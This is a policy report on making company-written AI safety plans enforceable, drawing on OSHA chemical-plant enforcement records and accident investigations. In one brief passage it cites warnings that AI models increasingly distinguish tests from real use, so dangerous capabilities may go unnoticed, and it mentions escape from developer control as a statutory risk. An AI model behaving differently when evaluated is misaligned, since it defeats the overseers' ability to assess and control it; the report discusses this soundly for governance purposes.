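# Making company-written AI safety plans enforceable

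## Company-written safety plans in AI and in chemical plants

A safety plan is a document in which a company sets out how it will prevent serious harm from its own activity. Governments require such plans in industries whose hazards differ too much from site to site for one detailed rulebook. California has required them from the largest developers of artificial intelligence since January 2026. American chemical plants that handle dangerous substances have operated under safety programmes they wrote themselves since 1992. The chemical industry therefore has three decades of inspections, charges, court rulings and accident reports, while the AI laws have hardly any enforcement history. This makes the chemical record the best available guide to what happens when officials try to hold a company to a plan it wrote itself.

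### Management-based regulation

Scholars call this approach management-based regulation. The state requires firms to plan and manage their own risks but does not dictate particular equipment or results. A conventional rule might name the type of valve a plant must install, and a performance standard might cap the concentration of a gas and let the plant choose how to meet it. Under management-based regulation, the plant itself works out what could go wrong and what to do about it.

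Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lazer gave an influential account of the idea in 2003. Coglianese and Crum (2025) restate it and apply it to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. The firm must write an internal plan for finding and monitoring risks, carry out protective procedures, and document the changes it makes in response. The definition in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) also includes penalties for failing to produce a plan and for failing to follow it. These are separate offences, and a legislature can create the first without the second.

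The case for company-written plans is that companies know their own operations better than regulators do. An official who writes a detailed rule has to know the right precaution for every site in advance, and chemical plants and food factories vary too much for that. Coglianese and Crum think the problem is worse in AI, because people put the same model to so many uses and developers keep changing it. Supporters of the new state laws make similar arguments. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, that California's law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and leaves government bodies to verify what the companies claim. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

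California's legislature first passed a more prescriptive bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability before they began training a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill he signed the next year, SB 53, dropped that requirement but still required developers to publish a safety plan.

If officials know too little to write the precautions, they may also know too little to judge whether the company's precautions are any good, or whether the company took them. Coglianese and Crum treat planning as insufficient by itself, comparing it to a dog's leash, which protects passers-by only while somebody holds the other end. They suggest that regulators might need access to a firm's risk documents, outside audits or, for systems with a bad record, the power to approve the plan.

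### What a frontier AI framework contains

The state AI laws require a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, from companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Frontier models are the most capable models, which the statutes define as those whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The harm at issue is "catastrophic risk". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the states define it almost identically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escapes the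 control of its developer or user.

Companies were writing AI safety plans before any law required them to. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, promised to publish one, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a plan in 2025.

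Most frameworks use thresholds, which are levels of AI capability or risk at which the plan calls for further safeguards. The company tests a model, usually before release, and compares the results with the threshold. One common threshold is the ability to give real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out this ability.

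Some safeguards limit what users can do with the model, and others protect it from theft. A company may train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that block dangerous answers. It may also tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. The governance part of the framework specifies who judges the test results, who may approve or stop a release, and what the company does after an incident.

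California requires safety plans to cover governance, mitigation, cybersecurity, the developer's use of national and international standards, and the risks of models used only inside the company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer may redact the published plan to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Before deploying a frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Outsiders can then compare what the company promised with its own account of what it did.

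How much the comparison reveals depends on how the plan is written. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* criticises the early voluntary plans for not defining a tolerable level of risk, which means that risk can keep rising while the safeguards become less adequate. Readers could not tell when a company had broken such a plan. Even a clear threshold depends on reliable tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

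Three American states and the European Union now have laws that call for plans of this kind. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, S.8828, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but companies do not have to publish a framework or undergo an independent audit until 1 January 2028. In Europe, the AI Act has since August 2025 required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. The Act leaves the form of the plan to a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter commit to writing and implementing a framework.

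### Process Safety Management

The chemical counterpart is Process Safety Management (PSM), a rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. OSHA published it on 24 February 1992 as the *Final Rule on Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*. Congress had called for such a rule in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, after a gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in 1989.

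The PSM rule covers a plant if one of its processes involves at least a set amount of a hazardous chemical. The threshold is 1,500 pounds for chlorine, for example, and 250 pounds for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal. For most flammable gases and liquids, it is 10,000 pounds in one location. Retail facilities and oil and gas drilling are exempt.

A process safety management (PSM) plan is a collection of analyses, procedures, permits and logs. The employer keeps these documents and does not send them to OSHA for approval, so an inspector usually first sees them on a visit. The rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, divides the work into 14 elements, each with its own lettered paragraph.

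| Element (paragraph) | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Employee participation (c) | Write down how workers take part, consult them on the hazard analyses and give them access to the results |
| Process safety information (d) | Compile the facts about the chemicals, the process and the equipment, including safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature and pressure |
| Process hazard analysis (e) | Have a team study what could go wrong and which safeguards exist, resolve the team's recommendations, and update the study at least every five years |
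| Operating procedures (f) | Write clear instructions for every phase from start-up to emergency shutdown, and certify each year that they are current |
| Training (g) | Train operators in the procedures, retrain them at least every three years, and record that each one understood |
| Contractors (h) | Look into outside firms' safety performance before hiring them, tell them about the hazards, and evaluate their work |
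| Pre-startup safety review (i) | Confirm, before chemicals enter a new or significantly modified process, that construction matches the design and that operators have had their training |
| Mechanical integrity (j) | Inspect, test and repair vessels, pipes, relief devices, controls and pumps under written procedures |
| Hot work permit (k) | Issue a permit for welding, cutting and other spark-producing work on or near the process |
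| Management of change (l) | Examine the technical basis and safety effects of a change before making it, unless the replacement meets the original design specification |
| Incident investigation (m) | Begin investigating any catastrophic release, or any event that could reasonably have caused one, within 48 hours, and keep the report for five years |
| Emergency planning and response (n) | Adopt an emergency action plan for the whole plant that also deals with small releases |
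| Compliance audits (o) | Check the plant's own compliance at least every three years and document that deficiencies have been corrected |
| Trade secrets (p) | Give the people who do the safety work the information they need even if it is secret, under a confidentiality agreement if the employer wants one |

OSHA set specific numbers for some of these requirements, such as the 48-hour limit for starting an investigation, so inspectors can easily check compliance. Other requirements refer the employer to published engineering codes. For example, inspection and testing procedures must follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which means the standards of bodies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Petroleum Institute.

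Much of the rule, though, takes its content from what the plant itself wrote. Under the mechanical integrity element, the employer must correct equipment that is outside "acceptable limits", which the rule defines by the plant's own process safety information. For example, the plant's engineers decide how thin a pipe wall may become. Once they have written that figure down, running the pipe with a thinner wall without correcting the fault or taking steps to assure safe operation violates federal law. Other parts of the rule are much less precise. A hazard analysis must be "appropriate to the complexity of the process", and the employer must address its findings "promptly". To prove a breach of these requirements, an official has to argue about engineering judgement and what counts as a reasonable delay.

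### The chemical regulators

OSHA enforces the PSM rule to protect workers. Some states, including California, run their own workplace safety programmes instead. OSHA's guide to the rule, *Process Safety Management*, says these programmes must have standards and enforcement at least as effective as the federal ones.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a companion to PSM, the Risk Management Program, to protect people and the environment beyond the plant fence. It shares many of PSM's elements, but companies must also estimate how far a release could spread and file their plans with the agency. Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations go further. They require operators of the most hazardous sites to send a safety report to regulators, who examine it and can prohibit operation if safety measures are seriously deficient.

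The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot fine companies or order them to do anything. In November 2023 it addressed five recommendations to Yenkin-Majestic, a paint and resin manufacturer, after an explosion at the company's plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed one employee and injured eight others. As of October 2026 the company had answered none of the CSB's three letters, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026). In the meantime it had pleaded guilty to a federal criminal charge over the same explosion, brought by prosecutors who could compel it to answer.

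The Board still operates, though its future is uncertain. The White House had proposed closing it, but Congress gave it $14 million for fiscal year 2026, according to JOIFF's *Congress steps in to preserve Chemical Safety Board after proposed shutdown* (2026). CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* again proposes no funding. Only two of the five seats are filled, which leaves the Board without a quorum, and both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. In September 2026, the Board's investigators released their final report on an explosion and fire at a Shell polymers plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania.

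### From inspection to citation to court

OSHA may inspect a plant after an accident or a worker's complaint, or under a planned programme. The inspector asks for the PSM documents, walks through the plant to compare them with the equipment and the work, and interviews employees, in private if necessary. If the agency concludes that the employer broke the rule, it issues a citation, a written charge that identifies the paragraph violated, describes what the employer did or failed to do, and sets a date for abatement (correction). The citation usually comes with a proposed fine. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, OSHA must issue it within six months of the violation.

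The employer then has 15 working days to respond. It can accept the citation, try to settle with OSHA's local office, or contest the charge. If it lets the deadline pass, the citation becomes a final order that no court may review. Contesting in good faith postpones the date by which the employer must correct the violation until the case ends.

Contested cases go to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a three-member body independent of OSHA. An administrative law judge hears the evidence first. The Secretary of Labor, who acts for OSHA, must show that the cited paragraph applied, that the employer did not comply with it, that employees had access to the hazard, and that the employer knew of the condition or could have known with reasonable diligence. Any commissioner may order a review of the judge's decision. If none does so within 30 days, the decision becomes final. Either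 side can then appeal to a federal court of appeals, which must accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

California's AI law has no such enforcement ladder. The state attorney general files a civil action directly, seeking a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the problem of proof is similar, because in both systems an official has to persuade a judge that a company departed from commitments it chose and worded itself.

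OSHA can more easily prove that a chemical plant missed a scheduled test than that its hazard analysis was inadequate. The agency's process safety management (PSM) standard requires a record of every test, with the date, the name of the person who did it and the equipment's serial number. If the plant's own schedule required a test of a relief valve, the device that vents a vessel before it bursts, and the log has no entry for it, OSHA has most of its case without knowing much about valves. If OSHA instead alleges that the hazard analysis was not appropriate to the complexity of the process, the plant will call engineers to say that it was, and OSHA will have to find engineers who disagree. For an AI developer's framework, as for a refinery's maintenance programme, the practical question is which features let an outsider prove a violation from records and which leave the outsider dependent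 on disputed expert judgment.

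## Which parts of chemical safety plans inspectors cited

OSHA's citations fall largely on the parts of a safety programme that leave records, as one would expect if OSHA relies on records to prove violations. Four of the 14 PSM elements (mechanical integrity, process safety information, process hazard analysis and operating procedures) together drew 70% to 76% of the citations in each of OSHA's three main tallies since 2007. Management of change drew 5% to 9%, and employee participation 1% to 3%. But the shares also depend on which plants OSHA visited, what it told inspectors to look for and how well the plants complied. A low share can mean that inspectors could not check a requirement, or that nearly every plant met it.

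### Citations by element

According to *PSM Regulation Citations* (Stroup, 1996), federal and state inspectors cited 384 establishments for 1,843 violations of the process safety management (PSM) rule in the three years after it took effect on 26 May 1992. Operating procedures, mechanical integrity and training accounted for nearly half of the violations. The next five most-cited elements, led by employee participation, accounted for more than 40%.

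Compliance deadlines explain some of this. Plants needed written operating procedures from the start, but the rule let them finish their first hazard analyses in stages up to May 1997, so an inspector in 1993 often had no overdue analysis to cite. Stroup links the shifts between elements to such deadlines.

The trade journal Inspectioneering analyzed citations under the mechanical integrity element, using OSHA data up to February 1995. Written procedures accounted for 41% of them, and inspection and testing for 30%. In most cases, the plant could not show from its procedures and records that its equipment was sound, but the inspector had not found defective equipment. OSHA cited one facility because its procedures relied on manufacturers' manuals but did not say who could get at them between 5 pm and 5 am, when the maintenance office was locked.

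Accidents, complaints or referrals prompted 73% of OSHA's early PSM inspections, according to *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall, 2012), a presentation by the agency's PSM coordinator. Refineries had more fatal or catastrophic releases than any other industry under the rule, including the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. In June 2007 OSHA therefore launched a refinery "emphasis programme", a campaign of planned inspections. OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009) reports 348 PSM citations at 14 refineries, about 25 each. More than half of them concerned just 18 specific requirements.

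The refinery inspections ended in 2011. Each took about 1,000 hours of OSHA's time, compared with 25 for an average OSHA inspection. Marshall reports 11.2 citations and about $76,800 in penalties per inspection over the whole programme, compared with 2.3 citations and $2,950 for PSM inspections before 2007. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Marshall's older average may include visits that found nothing. Stroup counted only establishments that received a citation and found about five violations per establishment in the early 1990s.

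A second programme, for chemical plants other than refineries, began as a pilot in July 2009 and went nationwide in November 2011. Its inspections were shorter and covered a few questions about selected units. By the end of the pilot, 173 inspections had led to citations. OSHA's reported average of 8.4 citations per inspection covers all its workplace rules, including those on respirators and electrical wiring. Of the 1,487 violations, 891 fell under PSM, which is about five per inspection.

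The table compares both programmes with federal enforcement from January 2017 to January 2020, as reported in *OSHA Process Safety Management Enforcement* by Wanko, who directed OSHA's chemical process safety office. The figures are percentages of PSM citations. Each percentage in the last column is an element's count divided by 988, the sum of the counts. That column is approximate because Wanko also gives a total of 761 PSM violations, which does not match the sum.

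| Element | Refineries, 2007–2011 | Chemical plants, 2009–2011 | All industries, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical integrity | 19.5 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Process safety information | 17.4 | 20.9 | 21.7 |
| Operating procedures | 17.1 | 14.0 | 16.9 |
| Process hazard analysis | 16.5 | 15.8 | 13.3 |
| Management of change | 9.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Incident investigation | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Contractors | 4.3 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
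| Compliance audits | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Training | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Emergency planning | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Employee participation | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Pre-startup safety review | not listed | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Hot work permit | not listed | 0.6 | not listed |

The ranking of the most-cited parts has barely changed, even when the number of citations has. *A Quick Review of Recent OSHA PSM Citations* (Schmoyer, 2019) reports 1,009 process safety management (PSM) citations in 2016 and 653 in 2017, a fall of 35%. Mechanical integrity ranked first and process safety information second in both years, and the mix of violations within mechanical integrity hardly changed. In 2022, however, operating procedures ranked first, according to *Detailed breakdown of PSM inspection data for 2022* from SAFTENG, a process safety website.

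### What proved a breach

An element such as mechanical integrity contains many separate requirements. The next table lists the requirements that inspectors cited most often, again as percentages of PSM citations.

| Requirement (sub-paragraph) | Refineries, 2007–2011 | Chemical plants, 2009–2011 | All industries, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document that equipment meets recognised practice (d)(3)(ii) | 7.0 | 7.0 | not listed |
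| Have written maintenance procedures (j)(2) | 3.7 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Correct faulty equipment (j)(5) | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Resolve hazard analysis findings (e)(5) | 5.1 | 3.5 | not listed |
| Keep accurate piping diagrams (d)(3)(i)(B) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Review changes before making them (l)(1) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Carry out inspections and tests (j)(4)(i) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Test often enough (j)(4)(iii) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

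The all-industry list is evidently incomplete, so the gaps in the last column do not mean that citations stopped. Wanko counts 48 recognised-practice citations in ammonia refrigeration alone, which should have put that requirement on the list.

An inspector can often prove a breach of the recognised-practice requirement by comparing two numbers. OSHA's *Attachment B Citation Summaries*, which paraphrases citations from the refinery programme's first year, describes a refinery heat exchanger with a maximum working pressure of 480 pounds per square inch, whose relief devices would not open until the pressure reached 540 and 600. At another site, workers had hung "do not close" tags on critical valves but had not locked them open. OSHA lets employers choose which published codes to apply, and an inspector can then compare the equipment with the chosen code.

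Inspectors can check a piping diagram, which shows how the pipes, valves and instruments of a process connect, just by walking through the plant with it. One refinery's diagram showed the valve on the inlet to a safety valve sealed open. The inspector found it chained shut, which would have cut the safety valve off from the equipment it protected.

A missing procedure is about as easy to prove. Some refineries had no written method for finding corrosion under insulation. Others had none for handling a pipe wall reading that was thicker than the previous one, a sign that one of the readings was wrong. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) also warns against corporate "boiler-plate" procedures, and traces every case of untested or badly tested equipment in the programme to a procedure that did not suit the site.

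The evidence on inspections and tests is usually a schedule and a log. OSHA cited refineries that had not inspected process piping as their own programmes required. One employer checked its hydrogen sulfide monitors and alarms only when they malfunctioned. Where a plant had set no suitable interval, inspectors could turn to published codes such as the American Petroleum Institute's piping code, which requires thickness measurements at least every five years on lines carrying the most dangerous materials and every ten years on the rest.

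The duty to correct faulty equipment depends on the plant's own limits. Inspectors found pipes thinner than the "retirement thickness" at which the plant had said it would replace them. At one refinery, they also used the company's own work orders as evidence, because orders marked "fix today" or "ASAP" had stayed open for a week or longer.

Companies can dispute what it means to address hazard analysis findings "promptly," but OSHA largely avoided such disputes by choosing cases where the dates made the delay obvious. A 2002 audit at one refinery listed 23 findings from 1996 that were still unresolved. Another refinery's procedures allowed three to five years, depending on the risk, and it missed its own deadlines. An AI framework that promised to act "promptly" on outside testers' findings would be open to the same dispute, and a dated list of findings would make it easier to settle.

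Dates do not help inspectors when a company closes a finding by deciding that it does not matter. An employer may reject a recommendation if it documents why no real hazard exists. At one refinery, the team warned that weak recertification training could lead to "Operator error, potential fire, explosion and death". The company rated the risk as low and took no action. OSHA still cited the company, but to win such a case it has to show that the rating was wrong.

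Changes that bypass review are harder to spot, because the inspector must first discover that something has changed. Some are easy to see, such as seven new heat exchangers on a crude oil unit. But OSHA also cited an employer for 47 changes to operating procedures and 58 to alarm settings, which an inspector would find only by comparing old and new versions.

Hazard analysis is the main exception to the idea that inspectors cite only what they can read off a record. It drew 13% to 17% of citations, although the rule's test of an "appropriate" analysis rests on expert judgement. The sub-paragraph containing that test drew only 2% to 3% of PSM citations in the chemical pilot and the 2017 to 2020 data. Many hazard analysis citations concerned unresolved findings, which partly explains the exception. Others identified a particular object that the analysis had ignored. Three successive analyses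 at one refinery, in 1997, 2002 and 2007, left out a rack of pipes above the control room. When OSHA cited human factors, meaning how well the equipment suits the people who use it, it usually named something the team had missed, such as a bypass valve that an operator could reach only by crawling across a pipe rack. It rarely alleged that the team had skipped the subject.

### Which plants OSHA visited and how hard it looked

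By 2009 OSHA expected that it or its state counterparts would inspect nearly all eligible refineries under the refinery programme. The programme excluded refineries in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, a scheme for employers with strong safety records, though OSHA could still inspect them after an accident or complaint.

The chemical pilot had patchier coverage, with planned inspections in three of OSHA's ten regions and unplanned ones in all ten, according to Michaels's *Continuance of PSM-Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program (Chemical NEP)*. More than 40% of the inspections were at ammonia refrigeration sites, such as food plants and cold stores, so the pilot's averages cover a mix of businesses, not just chemical manufacturers. The programme has covered the whole country since November 2011, and its current directive, OSHA's *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National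 Emphasis Program* (2017), provides for planned and unplanned inspections in every region. According to the National Law Review, OSHA took plants off its target list if it had inspected them under the earlier programme within the previous three years.

Inspections that follow an accident or complaint target plants where something has probably gone wrong, so they make violations look more common than they are. Only half of the 559 inspections that Wanko reports for 2017 to 2020 were planned, and 34% of all 559 found the employer in compliance. A few bad sites can also distort the totals. Two BP refineries accounted for 97% of the flagrant violations that inspectors found in the refining industry over three years, according to a Center for Public Integrity analysis reported in ISHN's *Two BP refineries account for 97 percent of willful violations* (2010).

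The citations also depended on inspectors' instructions. The refinery programme gave inspectors lists of questions with guidance on compliance, and Marshall attributes the pattern of citations partly to the lists' emphasis on process safety information, incident investigation and the elements that depend on engineering codes. Recognised practice came first among the cited requirements at least in part because OSHA had told inspectors to look there. Inspectors could also go beyond the lists, and Marshall notes that the questions led to many "off-script" citations. OSHA's 2007 directive for the programme told inspectors to put implementation ahead of documentation, yet many of the resulting charges still rested on documents.

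Recent changes in the totals mostly reflect how many plants received any citations. SAFTENG lists 344 federal PSM citations from 87 inspections in fiscal year 2024. The newest count, in SAFTENG's *OSHA Industry Profile Report*, is 251 citations from 65 inspections in the year to September 2025, with $1.65 million in penalties. Citations fell by 27%, but the average stayed at about four per inspection. OSHA's planned inspections of all kinds fell from 17,170 to 13,962 over the same two years, which suggests that citations fell more because OSHA inspected less than because plants became safer. SAFTENG's earlier counts are 414 citations from 100 inspections in 2018 and 347 from 66 in fiscal 2022.

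The inspection figure in OSHA's *Standards Cited by NAICS/Industry Profile* includes only inspections in which the agency cited the rule, so the 65 for 2025 leaves out plants that inspectors checked for PSM and did not cite. Citation counts also differ between OSHA sources. For 2022, SAFTENG found 347 citations in one source and 430 in another, and suspects that one uses the citation date and the other the date of the final order.

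A citation is also only a charge, so counts of citations issued include charges whether or not they are later upheld. For example, OSHA inspected BP's refinery in Oregon, Ohio, in late 2009 as part of the refinery programme. The Review Commission (OSHRC) records that 65 items alleging wilful PSM violations at the refinery then went before a judge.

### What a citation share can show

The number of citations for any requirement is roughly the product of four things:

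citations = inspections × share of plants in breach × chance that the inspector looks × chance that the inspector can prove it

OSHA's tallies give the left side of the equation. Whether a commitment is auditable, meaning an outsider can tell if it was kept or broken, depends on the last term. A low count could come from any of the other terms.

Citation counts alone don't show how often plants break a requirement. Employee participation drew 2.8% of PSM citations in the chemical pilot, or about 25 across the 173 inspections that led to citations. If, hypothetically, only 25 of those plants broke the requirement and inspectors caught them all, it would be well obeyed and easy to check. The count would also be 25 if 100 plants broke it, inspectors looked into it at half of them, and they could prove half of the violations they found. In that case, three-quarters of the violations would have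 gone unpunished.

Employee participation citations seem to have fallen partly because plants wrote the required plans and partly because failures to consult workers are harder to document. In the early 1990s, employee participation was the most cited of five elements that averaged more than 8% of citations each. In 1993, inspectors could easily cite a plant that lacked the required written plan for involving workers. That violation disappears once a plant writes the plan, which would account for much of the fall. A failure to consult workers leaves less evidence. OSHA's citation summaries contain four employee participation cases. One employer had no plan, another had a plan with large gaps, and a third kept its safety action items in software that workers could not open. Only the fourth was cited for failing to consult workers, in this case about how often operators needed refresher training.

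Several kinds of data could show whether a low citation count meant that plants obeyed a requirement or that inspectors missed violations. The most useful would be the number of plants where inspectors checked the requirement and found it met, which the published tallies omit. The refinery programme could have produced this number, because inspectors took the same questions to each refinery. If they had privately asked operators at every site whether managers consulted them, and nearly all had said yes, the low citation count would suggest that refineries were complying. The proportion of charges that OSHA withdrew or lost, broken down by element, would show where it had failed to prove violations.

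Comparing short inspections with long ones is a rougher test. Incident investigation drew 2.6% of PSM citations in the chemical pilot and 6.7% in the much longer refinery inspections, and management of change rose from 5.5% to 9.0%. Inspectors may therefore find some violations of these elements only when they have more time. But refineries may also have more leaks to investigate and more equipment changes to review, and OSHA had made incident investigation one of its priorities. Employee participation's share fell to 1.2%, which could mean that plants were complying or that more time does not help inspectors find these violations.

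Companies' own compliance audits are another independent measure. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Unmask Myriad Mistakes* describes common faults in elements that OSHA seldom cites. Plants often did no more than tick a box for the safety review of a change, and many did not verify that contractors' workers had the skills for their jobs. The article gives no rates and also describes many faults in the heavily cited elements, but it is evidence against the idea that a small share of citations means good compliance.

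Accident records provide another test of whether inspectors were citing things that matter. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) examined 79 incidents in a study sponsored by the American Chemistry Council, an industry association. The leading contributing factors were design, preventive maintenance, and safeguards and controls. These overlapped with OSHA's most common citations, which is evidence that inspectors were citing things that matter. The study can't show how often the seldom-cited elements fail without an inspector noticing, because it compared only the leading factors with the most common citations.

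## What accident investigators found in the plans

Citation counts leave out breaches that inspectors never found. Reports by the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reveal some of them, because its investigators compare a plant's safety documents with what its operators and equipment did. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, they reviewed more than 30,000 documents, held 370 interviews and examined five years of control-room data. But the Board investigates only plants that have had accidents, so its reports cannot show how many others had equally poor paperwork but no accident. Federal law also bars its conclusions from lawsuits for damages, so injured workers who sue have to prove the same facts again.

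Accidents at four plants between 2005 and 2013 showed different ways a safety programme can fail while its paperwork looks complete. At some of the plants an inspector could have cited the fatal defect beforehand, but at others the documents gave almost no hint of it.

### Texas City, 2005: requirements ticked off without being met

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed through relief valves into a drum, erupted from the drum's open stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near office trailers, some of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

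BP had written rules for most of this. According to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the start-up procedure called for operators to fill the tower to the midpoint of its level gauge, about six and a half feet up, and to leave the outflow valve on automatic. The start-up review policy required managers to confirm by signature that all non-essential people had left the unit and neighbouring units. The change policy required a hazard review before anyone placed a trailer near a process unit.

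Control-room data showed that operators routinely departed from the start-up procedure. In 15 of the 19 start-ups from April 2000 to the day of the explosion, they filled the tower beyond the range of the gauge. Only one start-up stayed within the limits for both level and pressure. Operators overfilled the tower because the level often swung sharply during start-up and a sudden loss of liquid could wreck the furnace. The procedure included no method for handling the swings. Managers still certified it every year as up to date, and let staff write "N/A" beside any step. On the day of the explosion, a trainee signed off numerous steps on a trainer's orders without knowing whether anyone had done them. Nobody carried out any part of the start-up review.

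For the first trailer, a team filled in the hazard checklist and correctly answered that the trailer would be within 350 feet of a process unit, which called for further analysis. No one on the team had learned how to do it, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout instead. Contractors moved in that November, although two safety actions were still open and the unit's superintendent had not approved the review. BP then put nine more trailers in the same area without any review.

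The maintenance records had similar gaps. A 1993 hazard analysis counted the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, but BP left them off its list of critical instruments. Technicians had no written procedures for testing them. Five instruments on the unit failed on the day of the explosion, including the gauge that showed the level falling while the tower filled. Maintenance staff could close a work order before anyone had done the work. Two months before the explosion, consultants hired by the refinery warned of a "check the box" mentality.

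An inspector who read only the documents would have found a certified procedure and completed checklists. To prove them false, the inspector would have had to compare them with something else, such as the control-room data or the trailers themselves. BP's own auditors had already found many of the faults. In 2001 they reported outdated procedures and changes made without review. In 2004 they found that a fifth of open safety actions were overdue and that many relief valves still lacked sizing calculations, a gap the refinery had known about for roughly ten years. The PSM rule requires a plant to keep its two most recent compliance audits, so OSHA could have used these reports to decide what to inspect.

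The CSB found that OSHA had carried out only one planned PSM inspection of the refinery, in 1998, before the explosion. Afterwards, OSHA identified 301 wilful violations there and issued what was then its largest fine. The rule had not changed in the meantime, so OSHA had missed violations earlier largely because it rarely inspected the refinery.

More frequent visits would have helped less with the hazard analysis. Three successive studies, in 1993, 1998 and 2003, failed to consider that someone might overfill the tower until liquid reached the drum. To cite the analysis as poor, OSHA would have needed engineers to testify that a competent team would have seen that possibility. It had already withdrawn a similar charge, a 1992 citation of a comparable drum and stack as unsafe, in a settlement after Amoco, then the refinery's owner, argued that the design met industry standards.

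Another charge would have been easier to prove. The rule says a hazard analysis must cover earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, and the 1998 update left out two documented incidents involving the drum. An inspector could have proved the omission by comparing the incident file with the analysis, but only for incidents recorded in the file. Of eight earlier releases from the drum's stack, three appeared in no BP database, and the company had investigated only two as safety incidents.

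### Williams Geismar, 2013: a recommendation closed without the fix

On 13 June 2013 a heat exchanger burst at the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killing two employees. Another 167 people reported injuries. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) traces the explosion to a change Williams had made 12 years earlier. The exchanger was one of a pair that heated a distillation column, and both relied on relief valves at the top of the column. In 2001 Williams fitted valves that let it isolate and clean one exchanger while the other ran. Closing these new valves also cut the idle exchanger off from the relief valves.

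By 2013 the idle exchanger had partly filled with liquid propane, and nobody at the plant knew. While looking into a drop in water flow, a supervisor probably opened the exchanger's hot-water valves. The propane expanded, and the steel shell burst about three minutes later. The supervisor and an operator died.

Williams's programme contained several checks that should have caught the hazard. The table compares its records with what investigators found.

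| Date | Entry in Williams's records | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | Start-up review form, approved by management | Questions on hazard analysis, operator training and relief valves left blank |
| March to April 2001 | Change review, with no need seen for a hazard analysis or for locking the valves open | Plant already running with the new valves |
| January 2010 | 2006 recommendation to lock open a valve on each exchanger, marked "Complete" | Valve locked open on the running exchanger only |
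| 2011 | New hazard analysis, with locked-open valves on both exchangers listed as a safeguard and overpressure rated "improbable" | Nobody had checked the equipment |
| 2012 | Recommendation to correct the diagram, marked "Complete" | New note on the diagram covered only the running exchanger |

Each check after 2006 relied on the record left by the previous one. In 2008 an engineering contractor warned Williams in a report and an email that the exchangers lacked protection from excess pressure. Williams did not open a new action because it believed the 2006 recommendation would deal with the problem. The 2011 team then took its safeguards from the tracking system, so it counted an item mistakenly marked "Complete" as a layer of protection.

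The wording of the recommendation also left room for error. It began "Consider locking open", so the company could have argued that thinking about it was enough. The team's facilitator wrongly believed that both exchangers ran at once, and locking open a valve on an idle exchanger would have seemed odd to the staff who had to do it. The CSB argues that a recommendation to install a relief valve on each exchanger would have been harder to carry out wrongly, since a relief valve is a fixed piece of equipment. A relief valve is also more reliable, since industry guidance assumes that it fails about one time in 100 when needed, compared with about one time in ten for a seal holding a valve open.

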